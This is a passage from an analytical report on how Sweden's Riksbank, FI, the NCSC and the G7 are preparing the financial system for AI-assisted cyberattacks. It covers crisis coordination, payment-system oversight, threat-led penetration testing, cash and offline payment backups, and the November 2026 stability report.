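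Each authority uses its own powers to carry out its part. The Riksbank can lend to a solvent bank that is short of money because incoming payments have stopped. It must also keep the government informed of important matters. FI can use its powers over the banks, and the Debt Office can tell worried savers what the deposit guarantee covers.

A bank that wants to reconnect before the others think it is safe can still do so, unless FI has grounds to stop it under the ordinary rules. The act also sets no time limit for activating the function. Three authorities must first jointly assess the situation, and an automated attack may be over in hours. The authorities can reduce the delay by agreeing beforehand who may decide at night and what would justify activation.

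They also have to recognise a systemic disruption among many ordinary ones. Financial firms in the EU sent in nearly 5,500 reports of serious IT incidents between January 2025 and the end of September 2026, or about 260 a month, according to European Banking Authority figures cited in Ploog's (2026) *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* ("The Riksbank warns of AI threat to banks"). The figures cover all kinds of IT disruption, and most incidents presumably concern one firm and need no joint response.

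The function partly meets Finance Sweden's May request for clear roles. The Riksbank leads the coordination, and firms remain responsible for their own systems. The act requires the Riksbank to cooperate with other relevant authorities but does not mention the NCSC or CERT-SE. Members still need to specify in their plans who will contact the security specialists, or several banks may call the same centre with the same question.

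### Oversight of payment systems

The Riksbank's oversight matters most for companies that run payment systems, which DORA does not cover. Under the amended act, the Riksbank can demand the information it needs for this oversight from these companies and their subcontractors. For instance, it could ask a payment company's data centre supplier how long it takes to install a critical patch.

This reaches further down the supply chain than a questionnaire sent only to the payment company. But if the Riksbank learns that a supplier takes three weeks to patch, it still has to persuade the company to change its contract or its supplier to get faster patches.

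The Riksbank also operates RIX, the system banks use to settle payments with each other. It can set the system's rules, so it has more direct influence there than over a private payment company, and the act lets it demand information from participants' subcontractors. A successful attack on RIX could hurt many banks at once, so weaknesses in the Riksbank's own security are also a systemic risk.

### One penetration test from start to finish

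The Riksbank's other practical tool is threat-led penetration testing, for which DORA and the EU's more detailed rules set out the procedure.

In a test of a large bank, a few trusted employees form a control team and prepare in secret. The staff who normally watch for break-ins do not know about it, because they would otherwise be unusually alert. The control team chooses which important services to include, such as card payments, and the authorities must approve the scope.

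An outside company then gathers threat intelligence on who might attack this bank and how. It may find employees' leaked passwords, a forgotten server that faces the internet, or a supplier that criminals have attacked before. It turns these findings into scenarios, such as a criminal group entering through the supplier and trying to reach the bank's payment records.

The testers, known as the red team, then spend at least twelve weeks trying to carry out the scenarios on the bank's live systems. They work slowly, as careful attackers would, and the control team can stop them if they might cause real damage. If they cannot get past the first obstacle, the control team may let them through. The bank then also learns how well it would detect and contain an intruder.

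Afterwards the bank tells its defenders about the test, and they compare records with the red team and replay the attack. This may show, for example, that an alarm went off on the ninth day but nobody followed it up. The bank then writes a remediation plan setting out how it will fix each weakness and what caused it. FI receives a summary of the findings and the plan, and the Riksbank issues its certificate, which confirms that the bank carried out the test properly but not that the bank is secure.

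A test like this gives much better evidence than a firm's self-assessment, but it covers one firm and takes months. The red team also imitates a patient human group, whereas the ESRB fears many fast attacks at once. Testers can use AI agents to imitate the speed, but a test of one bank cannot show what happens when other banks fail on the same day. Denmark's joint stress test in the summer came closer to testing this.

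The Riksbank can still learn about the system from these tests, because it sees several of them. If red teams get into four banks through the same kind of login service, the Riksbank has found a shared weakness that no bank could have found from its own test.

### Other ways to pay

Even with a good recovery plan, people may be unable to pay in their usual way for hours or days. In its *Payment preparedness* guidance, the Riksbank aims for households and companies to be able to make essential payments, including salaries, bills and purchases of basic goods, in all situations.

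In March 2026, four months before the ESRB's warning, the Riksbank advised households to keep SEK 1,000 in cash per adult. Its *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* (2026) also advised people to have several ways to pay, including cards and mobile services. The Riksbank cited the international situation and Sweden's high degree of digitalisation, so the advice was about disruptions in general rather than AI. It is still useful if a cyberattack stops digital payments.

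People need to have the cash at home before an attack, because if eight million adults each tried to withdraw SEK 1,000 once it had begun, banks would have to supply SEK 8 billion through cash machines that might also be down.

Finance Sweden argued in its May threat assessment that cash could not realistically play a major role in a crisis because people use it so little in normal times. It has a point, since cash is of little use if shops have no change or no longer accept it. But banks bear much of the cost of handling cash, which gives their association a reason to play down its value. A household with two adults could probably buy food for several days with SEK 2,000, but it could not pay its rent, and an employer could not pay salaries in cash.

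Offline card payments can cover some of this gap. The shop's terminal stores the purchase and sends it to the bank when the connection returns. The shop or the bank takes the risk that the customer has no money, so this works best for small purchases and short outages. Offline payment does not help if attackers have disabled the terminals.

The Riksbank also wants Sweden to depend less on foreign payment services. In its *Payments Report 2026*, published in March, it called on banks to develop services based on national and European systems, and above all to offer more instant payments. It wanted legislation if they did not. A second payment method protects customers only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses, so a card and a mobile app are poor backups for each other if both depend on the same bank's login system.

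The Riksbank has also proposed binding rules on how payment firms should prepare. In its reply, the bankers' association, Bankföreningen, asked for clear and predictable requirements with practical examples, but not requirements so detailed that firms would have to take measures their own risks did not justify. A rule limiting how long a bank's customers may be without card payments would fit this request better than one specifying which backup system the bank must buy.

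### The NCSC's assignment

Banks also depend on electricity and telecommunications, which the Riksbank's function does not cover. The government's July assignment to the NCSC covers the whole of society. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the centre was to be the contact point for AI developers, analyse risks, vulnerabilities and dependencies linked to advanced AI models, and identify the measures needed. It was also to coordinate Sweden's cybersecurity work on AI in European and international forums.

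This could also help banks. If an AI-assisted attack hits a power company, the NCSC can warn banks that use the same software before attackers reach them. The Riksbank's function would probably not learn of the attack until it affected payments.

The centre was to report to the government orally by 13 November, so the assignment did not require it to publish any results, and outsiders have little basis for judging what it achieved. Two weeks later, the NCSC gave its public advice on attacks with the Artex tool. The government had asked for this kind of work, though the centre might well have done it anyway.

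### The November stability report

The Riksbank published its Financial Stability Report 2026:2 on 30 November, six days after FI published its own. It announced the report in *Förhöjda risker för den finansiella stabiliteten* (2026) ("Elevated risks to financial stability"). The Riksbank attributed the elevated risks to geopolitical tension, the rapid development of advanced AI models, cyber threats, and long-term interest rates that had risen and fluctuated during the year.

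It saw a growing risk of complex cyberattacks, particularly on critical infrastructure, Ploog reported. It therefore wanted financial firms to keep developing their cybersecurity and strengthening their digital resilience. It also considered the Swedish system well placed to manage disruptions, according to The News International's *Swedish bank breaks silence on growing cyber threats* (2026).

In May, the war in the Middle East dominated the Riksbank's analysis, and the bank warned that a longer war could push up inflation and interest rates while weakening the economy. In the slides for its May press conference, *The war in the Middle East increases uncertainty* (2026), cyber risk came seventh. In November, the Riksbank gave AI models and cyber threats among its first reasons for the elevated risks.

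This change of emphasis fits the events between the two reports, including the incidents with AI agents in July and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British authorities saw from September. But the order of topics is only rough evidence of how worried the Riksbank was about cyber risk, which could also have moved up because it had become less worried about something else.

The Riksbank's advice changed less than its description of the threat. In May it had already told important financial firms to keep strengthening their operational preparedness, and had urged those that had not adapted their cybersecurity to AI to act quickly. Its November advice to continue this work was no more urgent. But by then the Riksbank led a function in which the most important payment firms had binding duties, so it depended less on general advice than in the spring.

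The Riksbank was also concerned about AI as an investment, pointing to recent market volatility, especially over how companies finance AI expansion. A fall in the value of AI companies and a cyberattack on a bank require different defences, but they could make each other worse, since customers already nervous about falling markets may react more strongly when their bank's app stops working.

The Riksbank, FI, the Debt Office and the government were due to meet in the Financial Stability Council on 7 December, according to Regeringskansliet's *Möte i Finansiella stabilitetsrådet 7 december* (2026) ("Meeting of the Financial Stability Council on 7 December").

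### The G7's exercises

At a meeting in Bangkok in October, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors decided to hold joint tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, Colliander reported, citing Reuters. In these exercises, officials talk through a simulated attack without touching any live systems. The ministers and governors plan to use the results to test their routines and revise their crisis manuals. Private financial institutions may take part in some scenarios.

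Sweden is not a G7 member and has no seat in this work. It could still benefit, because France, Germany and Italy are in both the G7 and the EU and can share the lessons in European bodies where FI and the Riksbank take part. The revised manuals may also affect Sweden directly. For example, if G7 authorities agree to disconnect an infected payment network within an hour, Swedish banks that use it need to know about that plan beforehand.

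A tabletop exercise works well for revealing confusion about who decides, but it cannot show whether a bank's backups work. Sweden can run both tabletop exercises and exercises that test backups itself, since the amended act requires important payment firms to make sure their staff take part in exercises.

### Shared risks within and beyond Swedish reach

Sweden's arrangements are strongest against confusion after several payment firms have failed at once. FI complained in 2022 that no joint body existed to manage such a crisis, but one now does. This body can also limit a loss of confidence, because savers are less likely to move their money if the Riksbank, the Debt Office and the banks all say the same thing about what has happened and when payments will resume.

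The function is less useful when resources are short. If ten firms need the same security consultants, its members can agree that the payment system should get help first, but they cannot make a consultant break a contract with another customer. Firms could settle this in advance by writing such priorities into their contracts.

The function can invite a shared supplier, such as a cloud provider, to a crisis meeting, and the Riksbank can demand information from some subcontractors, but neither can make a global company restore service to its Swedish customers first. Handling a cross-border crisis also depends on the EU framework for coordinating responses to cyber incidents, which still had shortcomings when the ESRB assessed it in June.

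Sweden has little control over flaws in common software, because usually only the software's maker or maintainers can fix them for everyone. It can help firms install patches faster and keep payments going in the meantime. It has even less influence over how capable AI models become, who can download them and whether the United States restricts their export. Better access to defensive models would help Swedish banks find flaws in their own systems, but it would not stop a criminal abroad from using an open model against them.
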